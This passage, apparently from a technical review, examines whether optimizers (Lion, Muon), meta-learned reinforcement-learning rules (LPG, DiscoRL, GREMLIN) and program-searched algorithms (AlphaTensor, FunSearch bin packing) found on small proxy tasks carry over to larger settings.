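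These results are closer to Google's own finding on the 1.6-trillion-token dataset than to the speedups it found on smaller ones. Lion, which was discovered on 20-minute proxy tasks, trained models with billions of parameters about as well as the standard optimizers while using less memory, but its speed advantage did not carry over to large-scale language modelling.

### Muon, a rule designed by people

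Muon is a useful comparison because people designed it, but they also developed it on small tasks. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page, its early successes included cutting the record time for training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, and improving the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

Muon evens out the directions of each weight matrix's averaged gradient, M, without computing a singular value decomposition, which would be slow. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get X, then repeats the following step five times:

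X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This changes only the singular values, which measure the matrix's strength in each direction, and each one follows the same polynomial:

f(x) = 3.4445 x − 4.7750 x³ + 2.0315 x⁵

For example, if M has singular values of 4 and 0.4, the division reduces them to 0.995 and 0.0995. Five rounds then turn them into 0.70 and 0.71, almost eliminating the tenfold difference. The values do not settle at exactly 1, but getting them closer to 1 brings little benefit. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that ten rounds performed no better than five.

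The search that found Lion was unlikely to find such a rule. It started from AdamW, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its search space lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimizers. One of these is Shampoo, which also treats each weight matrix as a whole and reduces to Muon's update without its running averages. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, all the fastest optimizers worked on whole matrices. The search space may therefore have limited Lion at least as much as the proxy tasks did.

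### What Muon needed before it could scale

The original Muon did not fully carry over either, as its advantage over AdamW shrank when Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI trained larger models on more text. The weights and layer outputs kept growing beyond the range in which the 16-bit number format is precise. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW.

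Semenov and colleagues later confirmed that adding weight decay to all parameters greatly improved Muon at all three model sizes they tested. A short speed contest could easily miss the need for weight decay, because the weights have little time to grow.

The second change concerned step size. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the squared entries of UVᵀ sum to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the number of entries, AB, and taking the square root gives a typical entry of

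1 / √max(A, B)

The typical entry of Muon's update is 0.031 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix but only 0.0078 for one with 16,384 rows, so the larger matrix would learn more slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied every update by 0.2 √max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions. This brings the typical entry to 0.2, close to AdamW's, so engineers could reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW.

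Qiu and colleagues argue that this correction is wrong. By their analysis, the learning rate for Muon's uncorrected update should scale with √(outputs/inputs), which stays constant as a square matrix grows. Liu and colleagues' correction would double the update when the width goes from 1,024 to 4,096, unless the learning rate falls to compensate. The machine-learning library PyTorch offers several of these scaling rules and uses the original one by default.

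Using Muon on very large models also required engineering work. AdamW handles each parameter separately, so a cluster can divide its calculations among machines in any way. Muon needs the complete gradient matrix, so Liu and colleagues wrote a version that gathers the pieces before each update. They used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

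Later models added further safeguards. Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon called MuonClip, which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rescales parts of the attention layers to prevent sudden jumps in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that avoids the same problem by normalizing the inputs to attention. The model uses Muon for most of the network and AdamW for some parts, including the embeddings and the output layer.

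### Why the measured speedups disagree

Estimates of how much Lion and Muon save differ widely:

| Optimizer and test | Model size (parameters) | Speedup over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lion, Chen and colleagues, PG-19 | 336 million | 1.5× |
| Lion, Chen and colleagues, PG-19 | 731 million | 2× |
| Lion, Chen and colleagues, 1.6-trillion-token dataset | 1.1 to 7.5 billion | None visible in perplexity |
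| Lion, Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million | Up to 5% slower, sometimes faster |
| Muon, Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | About 2× |
| Muon, Wen and colleagues | 130 million | About 1.3× |
| Muon, Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | About 1.1× |
| Muon, Qiu and colleagues, with their scaling rules | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4× |

Small tuning errors can produce differences of this size. A language model's loss falls very slowly as compute increases, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At that rate, a baseline whose loss is 0.5% too high would make a new optimizer look about 10% faster.

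Wen and colleagues found that the speedups of Muon and similar optimizers rose with the amount of training text per parameter. Muon was the best at up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates fitted to each matrix's gradients, did better at 160. At 1.2 billion parameters, both were only about as fast as NAdamW, a minor variant of Adam.

Batch size probably explains much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. Wen and colleagues point out that the other team tuned most thoroughly with small batches, where gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps. They also used higher learning rates and tuned Muon's rate separately for different parts of the network.

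From 16 runs, Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger experiments have been more favourable to Muon, though under different conditions. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA, on datasets of one and three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, and they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. SOAP first had to be changed, because at large batch sizes its coordinates lagged behind the current gradients and the loss spiked. Updating the coordinates at every step and estimating them differently removed the spikes.

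## Reinforcement-learning rules found in grid worlds and in Atari games

An optimizer such as Lion or Muon only has to lower a given loss function. In reinforcement learning, the learning rule also determines what the agent should predict and which actions to repeat. Researchers have searched for such rules on both toy tasks and full video games, and comparing these searches shows how much the choice of proxy matters.

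### Learning how to learn from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, most algorithms also learn a value function, which predicts the return from each situation. They improve it by bootstrapping, which moves each prediction toward a target computed from the reward and the next prediction. If γ = 0.99, the reward is 1 and the predicted return from the next situation is 10, the target for the current situation is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

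Researchers designed the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms by hand. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy and uses a value function to judge whether each action turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later method, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Researchers can instead meta-train a learning rule to replace such methods, optimizing it to raise the agent's return. Only the rule carries over to a new game, where a new agent starts from random weights.

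### A rule from 15 toy environments

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) meta-trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) on 15 toy tasks. Ten were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, placed at fixed positions in five of the tasks and at random positions in the other five. The remaining five tasks were chains in which the agent's first choice determined a reward up to 50 steps later. In most of the 15 tasks, the agent was a table with a separate entry for each state, not a neural network.

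In each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy π and a vector y of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so later rewards can affect the updates for earlier actions. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of an episode, the probability of the action a that the agent took, and y for the current and next states. It returns a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's parameters move in the direction

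Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − c ∇ D(y ‖ ŷ)

where D measures how far y is from its target and c is a constant. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely. If a tabular agent has two equally likely actions, a learning rate of 0.1 and π̂ = 2, one update raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.50 to 0.55. The vector y helps only if the LSTM learns to use it, so meta-training had to find both a meaning for y and a way to exploit it. Oh and colleagues found that y came to encode something close to a value function, at several discount factors at once.

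LPG beat A2C on most of the toy tasks. On Atari, it trained agents that outscored humans on 14 of 57 games, although none of the tasks used to discover it had images. It still performed worse than A2C across the Atari games overall. It did better than A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout, and converged too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

The test was not fully held out, because the team chose the best version of the rule and the agents' settings based on results from two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing. As with Celo2, the step size did not have to transfer. Agents on the toy chains mostly used plain gradient descent with learning rates of 20 to 80, while agents on Atari used Adam with a rate of 0.0005.

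### Which toy levels help

LPG did better on Atari when its meta-training included more toy environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped especially. But Oh and colleagues compared only three sets of environments, which differed in both the number and the kind of tasks. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues separated the effects of number and kind in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023). They meta-trained LPG on sets of up to 1,024 randomly generated grid-world levels and tested it on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games.

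Larger sets of random levels gave better results, but five hand-designed levels with delayed and random rewards did better than 64 random ones. On one game, Asterix, those five beat even the set of 1,024. Most random levels apparently contain few of the difficulties a general rule has to handle. Long detours around walls, for example, rarely arise by chance.

Jackson and colleagues then automated the choice of levels. They scored each level by the difference in final return between an agent trained with A2C and one trained with the learned rule. A high score marks a level that an ordinary algorithm can learn but the current rule cannot. Training on high-scoring levels led to better transfer than training on the same number of random ones, although the gap narrowed as the sets grew. Replacing A2C with a perfect policy made the score less useful. The researchers suspect that the score then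 favoured artificially difficult levels, since a perfect policy needs no training.

The full method, GROOVE, keeps choosing levels this way throughout meta-training. After training only on grid worlds, it beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one. Better selection of toy tasks thus narrowed the gap with the best hand-designed algorithms, though GROOVE still performed worse than they did.

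### Evolved loss functions

A rule can also be a short formula. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved loss functions with up to 20 operations, much as the Lion search evolved optimizers. Each loss function had to do well on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, before it was tested on harder tasks. One search tested about 20,000 loss functions on 300 CPUs in three days.

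In their searches from random starting programs, evolution found DQN's loss without the discount factor when CartPole was the only task, and with it when a lunar-landing task was added. Both searches reached the maximum score on their own tasks, so the score on CartPole, an easy proxy, did not reveal the defect. Undiscounted returns stay small in CartPole because its episodes are short, but they can grow without limit in a task that never ends.

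When the search started from DQN and used three small maze tasks alongside CartPole, it found a loss called DQNReg:

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a), with δ = Q(s, a) − [r + γ max Q′(s′, ·)]

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted return from action a, s′ is the next state, and Q′ is a slightly older copy of the value network. The first term is DQN's usual loss. The second lowers predicted values, counteracting DQN's tendency to overestimate. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each value settles 0.05 below its target. Since the target includes another predicted value that is also too low, the shortfall can build up to 0.05/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends, or 5 when γ = 0.99. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's values stayed well below the true ones. The agent can still act well if the best action keeps the highest value. But the shortfall doesn't scale with the rewards, so the constant 0.1 may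 need adjusting for tasks with much smaller or larger rewards.

The researchers then tried DQNReg on four Atari games:

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,390.4 | 2,097.5 | 734.7 | 1,364.5 |
| Bowling | 80.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 50.4 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |

DQNReg had the best score on all four games, although the search that found it used no image-based tasks. The size of its lead is less certain, since the other scores came from earlier papers and DQNReg's came from its best snapshot in training. Four games are also a small sample. In a blog post with the same title, Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) took the results as a sign that diverse tasks that take little compute could produce rules that generalize very widely.

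### How DiscoRL learns its rule

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* article *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used complex environments for the search itself. Their method, DiscoRL, keeps LPG's basic idea of training many agents at once, each in its own environment. All the agents share one rule, a neural network called the meta-network. One round of discovery works as follows:

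1. An agent plays its game. Its network outputs a policy, ordinary action values, and further predictions with no preset meaning.
2. The meta-network reads these outputs along with the rewards and the ends of episodes. It returns a target for the policy and one for each of the free predictions.
3. The agent takes a gradient step that moves its outputs towards the targets.
4. After 20 such updates, the outer loop measures how well the agent now plays and works out how a change in the meta-network would have altered the result.

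The last step gives the meta-gradient. If φ stands for the meta-network's weights, θ₂₀ for the agent's parameters after 20 updates and J for its expected return, the chain rule gives

∇_φ J = (∂θ₂₀/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_θ J(θ₂₀)

Suppose φ is a single number and each update adds 0.5φ to an agent's only parameter, θ, which starts at 0. After 20 updates, θ = 10φ. If the return is −(θ − 3)² and φ = 0.1, then θ = 1 and the return rises at a rate of 4 per unit of θ, or 40 per unit of φ, so the outer loop increases φ. In DiscoRL, each update also depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to carry the derivative back through all 20.

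A window of 20 updates is a very small part of an agent's training, which lasted 20 million to 200 million steps. The windows cover every stage of training, but the meta-gradient misses effects that take more than 20 updates to appear. The short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found in learning rates could therefore arise here.

Several design choices let the rule work with agents and games unlike those used in discovery. The meta-network receives only the agent's outputs, not the screen image, so it can be used with any kind of observation. It applies the same weights to every action, so the number of actions can vary. It also sets targets for the agent's outputs instead of changing the agent's parameters directly, and backpropagation turns those targets into parameter changes, whatever the size of the agent's network.

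### Results on Atari and on unseen games

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with it on those games reached an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) of 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This was higher than the score of any earlier hand-designed rule, but it does not measure transfer because the rule was discovered on the same games.

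To test transfer, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues then applied Disco57 unchanged to ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They also tried it on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On these benchmarks, it beat or was competitive with leading hand-designed algorithms. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used to discover it.

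The team then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery set, bringing it to 103 environments. The resulting rule, Disco103, was stronger than Disco57. Its results on ProcGen no longer count as transfer, but Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were still unseen. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. Several of these factors changed between Disco57 and Disco103, so comparing the two rules cannot show which mattered most.

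The meta-gradient reduces the compute needed for discovery on full games because it improves one rule continuously instead of requiring separate training runs for thousands of candidates. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three of the longest agent lifetimes. The search for Disco103 still used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, far more than the 16 cores and 24 hours that LPG needed.

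### The same process on 57 grid worlds

The *Nature* article also includes a controlled comparison of proxies. The researchers ran the same discovery process on 57 grid-world tasks instead of the 57 Atari games, then tested the resulting rule on Atari. It did much worse than Disco57. This is better evidence about proxies than a comparison of LPG with DiscoRL, which differ in their networks, outputs and scale of meta-training. Here the discovery method and the number of tasks were the same, so the gap must come from the content of the tasks. The most obvious difference is that Atari games are far more complex.

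A separate ablation kept the Atari games but used a smaller agent network during discovery. The resulting rule was also weaker on Atari. The network used during discovery therefore matters as well as the task, perhaps because large networks respond differently to the same training targets. The two effects may overlap, since a grid world requires little of a large network's capacity.

Disco57 had an advantage in the comparison because it was tested on the games it was discovered on, while the grid-world rule had to transfer to a new kind of task. This advantage, as well as complexity, may explain some of the gap. Disco57 also succeeded on ProcGen and NetHack, so it doesn't rely just on peculiarities of Atari, but only a test of both rules on unseen games like these would show how much of the gap remains.

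"Complexity" covers several differences, including images, longer episodes, harder exploration and more varied rewards, and a single comparison cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the number of tasks is unimportant, because that number was fixed at 57. The results of Jackson and colleagues suggest that a larger or better-chosen set of grid worlds would have done better, though perhaps not as well as Atari.

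Celo2 transferred from four toy tasks to large language models, so simple proxies sometimes work. But Celo2 minimizes a loss that people specify, while DiscoRL's rule must determine what agents should predict and how to assign credit for delayed rewards. Toy tasks may provide too little training in either.

### Random games and small agents

A later experiment tried a different source of cheap tasks. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, ran DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule trained agents better than its untrained starting version on all 26 games tested, including six that people had designed. These are the average returns on those six after 4 million steps, where higher is better:

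| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On four random games not used in discovery, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. But it trailed DQN on every human-designed task, so success on new tasks from the same family again overstated how well the rule would do elsewhere. The random games gave rewards at every step and lasted only 128 steps, so the rule may not have learned to handle delayed rewards. Its weakness could also come from too little meta-training, since it was trained on about 150 times less experience than Disco57.

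Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six tasks, including two Atari games from its own discovery set. Gaspard's setup was very different from that of the *Nature* article, with small networks, short training runs, and the console's memory contents as input instead of screen images. A rule discovered with large image-based agents may not keep its advantage when the agent is smaller and trained for less time.

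*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) investigates why Disco103 adapts to new tasks. The rule keeps a memory throughout an agent's training. When Luo multiplied all rewards in a simple ball-catching game by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with factors of 1 or more. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards in this game, but it made no such difference in MinAtar's Breakout.

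Luo also found that Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN after a sudden reversal of the game's controls came from how quickly each method discarded old data, not from the learned rule. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster at first, but when Luo gave both methods equally large stores of past experience, DQN recovered slightly faster.

### Which forms of rule generalize

Transfer depends on more than the meta-training tasks. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) held the tasks fixed and compared ways of producing a rule. They trained neural-network rules directly, copied them into new networks of the same or half the width, and fitted formulas to them. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini language model propose code, starting from a hand-designed algorithm. In most experiments, meta-training used either one simulated robot or four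 MinAtar games, and the tests included other robots and games.

For one component of PPO, the language model's versions did worst on the meta-training tasks and best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which already worked on a wide range of tasks. The neural-network rules fitted the meta-training tasks better but generalized less well. Similarly, the language model's best alternative to a learned optimizer with memory was almost identical to Adam, and it beat the learned optimizer on new environments.

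The language model, o3-mini, did badly when it had to use many unfamiliar inputs. One version of the optimizer has no memory and uses measurements such as how many of the agent's units have stopped responding. For that version, only the neural-network rules worked well. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer language models may handle such inputs better.

Copying a rule into another network often improved transfer slightly without requiring extra experience. When Goldie and colleagues meta-trained LPG on grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a copy with layers half as wide did better than the original. Copying may help by smoothing away details specific to the training tasks.

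Goldie and colleagues found that formulas did not generalize better than networks, although Chen and colleagues had suggested they would after finding Lion. This is only indirect evidence against simple formulas, because Goldie and colleagues fitted theirs to imitate existing networks, whereas the Lion search scored each formula by how well it trained a model. Searching that way in reinforcement learning would have needed too many runs.

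The comparison also favoured the language model because its optimizers used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for the starting algorithm in each test environment, while the neural-network optimizers had to produce suitable step sizes on their own. Each method had only one meta-training run per setting, so a second run might change some rankings.

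## Algorithms and heuristics found by program search on small instances

Some algorithms found on small instances are proven to work on large ones. A scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, for example, also works for much larger matrices. Optimizers and reinforcement-learning rules found on small tasks have no such proof, so researchers have to test them on large tasks. Program search has also produced rules for packing items into bins, which lack a similar proof and often do badly outside the conditions of the search.

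### How a 4×4 scheme covers every size

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, A and B, takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. Faster schemes add entries together before multiplying. A typical product is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of such products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven products instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his scheme to the blocks and again within each block product takes 7² = 49 multiplications.

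The entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two N×N matrices, a program cuts each into 16 blocks and applies the 4×4 scheme to the blocks. This works because the scheme always keeps entries of A to the left of entries of B, and the order matters when multiplying matrices. Each product is now a smaller matrix multiplication, so the program can apply the scheme again. With R products per round, the total work is

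T(N) = R · T(N/4) + cN²

where cN² is the cost of the additions. After log₄ N rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the program has done N^(log₄ R) multiplications. The exponent is 3 for the usual method, log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 for a scheme with 48 products. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that means 68.7 billion, 13.8 billion and 12.2 billion multiplications.

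To verify a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, a computer expands the products and compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. If they all match, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices, no matter how noisy or biased the search was. Recursion extends it to larger matrices.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called AlphaTensor to search for algorithms by playing a game. The game starts from the table of coefficients that defines matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product and loses the agent a point. The game ends when the table contains only zeros, which proves that the chosen products form a correct algorithm.

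AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 products, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme that leaves an unwanted 2a₁₁b₁₁ term is correct modulo 2 but wrong for ordinary numbers, so checking a scheme modulo 2 proves it only for that arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor cut the products needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

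AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. In this case, the programs searched for matrix multiplication schemes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), they matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. One improvement was a 4×4 scheme with 48 products that used complex numbers. This was little help for real matrices, because a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers.

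| Scheme | Products for 4×4 | Exponent | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 3 | All ordinary arithmetic |
| Strassen's, at two levels | 49 | 2.807 | All ordinary arithmetic |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | 2.777 | Modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 follow-up | 48 | 2.792 | Any arithmetic that allows halving |

### Why a better exponent may not save time

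A lower exponent reduces the operation count only when the matrices are large enough to make up for extra additions. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut the additions and other minor operations in the 48-product scheme from 315 to 204. This brings the total to about 7.375 N^2.792 operations, compared with 5.73 N^2.807 for an efficient version of Strassen's scheme. By these leading terms, the new scheme needs fewer operations only when N exceeds about 24 million, a size at which a single matrix would fill more than four petabytes.

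Both schemes have variants that first convert the matrices to another form, which lowers the constants to 5.67 and 5. The crossover then falls to about 4,500, but this figure leaves out the computation needed for the conversion, which would probably raise it.

Operation counts also leave out the time a chip spends moving data. Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran a second search that rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed. The search looked for schemes that multiply 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by splitting them once into a 4×4 grid of blocks and using existing software to multiply the blocks. On both an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU, the resulting schemes ran faster than Strassen's despite using more additions, because the compiler could combine the additions efficiently. The gains carried over to larger matrices, but schemes tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Speed therefore had to be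 measured on each chip, even though the proof guaranteed a correct answer on all of them.

The lowest known upper bounds on the matrix multiplication exponent come from an indirect method that, as Fawzi and colleagues note, does not yield practical algorithms. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. It used a theorem that turns any valid solution of a certain optimization problem into a bound on the exponent, so a less effective search for solutions would have given a weaker bound but not a false one. AlphaEvolve improved the search program, which accounted for about two-fifths of the gain.

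### Patterns that people had to prove or check

Some small results need a general proof because recursion does not extend them. AlphaTensor also found schemes for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs) by a vector. The researchers saw a pattern in the schemes for sizes 3 to 6 and wrote it out for any size n. Those four cases only suggested that the pattern was general, but the researchers then proved that it always works and needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the earlier method.

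A pattern can also guide a search when it hasn't been proved to hold in general. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In FunSearch, a language model rewrites a short function, a computer scores each version, and good versions go into later prompts. The team used it to build admissible sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine small cap sets (sets of points with no three on a line) into large ones in higher dimensions.

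Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in the code for strings of length 12. They then searched only symmetric sets and found large ones for lengths 15 and 24, which raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Restricting the search to symmetric sets was a guess, but the new bound is secure because a computer can check each set directly.

### FunSearch's rules for packing bins

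In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best-fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best-fit and generated on the order of a million programs to evolve a function that scores every available bin.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for packing items into bins, running separate searches for two distributions of item sizes. The first search used 20 instances of 120 items each, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that held 150. They picked the winner on instances of 250 items and tested it on instances of up to 1,000. The second search used five instances of 5,000 items, with sizes from a Weibull distribution (here a lopsided bell curve) and bins that held 100, and they tested the result on up to 100,000 items. To help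 the rules work on instances of other sizes, they excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins.

The table shows how far each rule exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins needed:

| Test instances | Best-fit | FunSearch | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.51 |
| Uniform, 250 items | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.87 |
| Uniform, 500 items | 5.37% | 3.11% | 2.26 |
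| Uniform, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% | 3.30 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 3.90% | 0.32% | 3.58 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% | 3.76 |

The margins over best-fit grew with size, unlike those of many optimizers. A rough calculation suggests that the evolved rule wastes a nearly fixed number of bins, while best-fit's waste grows from about 80 bins for 5,000 items to about 1,500 for 100,000. The average Weibull item fills about 40% of a bin, so 5,000 items need at least 2,000 bins, and the evolved rule's excess of 0.68% is about 14 bins. Its excess is still only about 13 bins for 10,000 items and 12 for 100,000. The wasted bins are probably those that had not yet received a well-fitting item when the items ran out.

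The Weibull result did not depend much on luck in the search. Ten separate searches produced rules with an average excess of 0.44% on 10,000 items, and all ten rules beat best-fit.

### How the evolved rule differs from best-fit

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reduces the rule for uniform items, a list of if-statements, to a simple strategy. If an item would leave at most 7 units of space in some bin, the rule puts it in one of the bins where it fits most tightly. Otherwise it uses a bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary.

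Suppose an item of size 45 arrives when the open bins have 60 and 95 units free. Best-fit puts it in the bin with 60 units free, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill, because the smallest item has size 20. The evolved rule puts it in the other bin, leaving 50 units, enough for another item.

This strategy needs a steady supply of items to fill the bins it keeps open. Herrmann and Pallez found that best-fit did better on average with fewer than 90 items. The search used instances of 120 items, and it would probably have rejected the strategy on a somewhat smaller proxy.

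The strategy also works poorly when items are too small. If every item had size 10, the evolved rule would stop filling a bin after 12 items, because a 13th would leave a gap of 20. Best-fit would put 15 in each bin, so the evolved rule would use 25% more bins.

### Tests on other kinds of items

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 bin-packing instances from 12 datasets. Best-fit performed best overall, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and was best or tied for best on all but two datasets. FunSearch's uniform rule came second overall. Its Weibull rule used on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound and came last on every dataset, including one that also had Weibull items, though with different parameters.

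Narrow tests also gave the wrong order for two other rules in the comparison, EoH and EoC, which came from a project called Evolution of Heuristics. EoH beat EoC in the project's own tests, but on the wider set EoC ranked fourth and EoH eighth.

Some of these failures may come from fixed numbers in the code. A gap of 7 is small in a bin that holds 150, but the benchmark included bins with capacities up to 1.5 million, where 7 is a far smaller fraction of the capacity. Sim and colleagues retuned the constants, saw little improvement, and concluded that tuning could not fix such specialized rules. But they retuned on the original distributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether constants chosen for the new items would have helped.

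Herrmann and Pallez provide better evidence on that question. They replaced the evolved code with a rule with only two thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the space to leave otherwise. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the original uniform items and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull items. It also beat best-fit and the evolved rules on the other uniform and Weibull distributions they tried. The strategy therefore works on some new distributions if users reset its constants, much as they set Lion's learning rate for each model. It still does badly when items are few or very small.

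The success of such a simple rule also makes FunSearch's margins over best-fit less impressive. Both the evolved rules and the two-threshold rule exploit a known distribution of item sizes, which best-fit does not need. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier published rule designed for these distributions, so FunSearch had no specialized rule to beat. They could tune their two-threshold rule in a few minutes on a laptop, though they acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find it.

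*RAISE* (2026) found the same weakness in newer evolved rules when it tested them on item distributions not used in the search. On uniformly distributed items, EoH wasted 5.2% of the bin space and best-fit wasted 1.7%. On normally distributed items, the figures were 6.3% and 2.8%. A method trained on several distributions did no better than EoH. The paper's own method also searches for instances on which the current rule does badly and uses them to improve the rule. The resulting rules beat best-fit on instances of at least 5,000 items, but best-fit remained strong at 1,000.

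Narrow tests are still common. *POETS* (2026) evolves rules on 5,000 Weibull items and labels a test on 10,000 items from the same distribution "out-of-distribution". That test measures transfer to larger instances, which had already worked well for FunSearch, but not transfer to different item sizes, where most of the failures occurred.

### What an exact score covers

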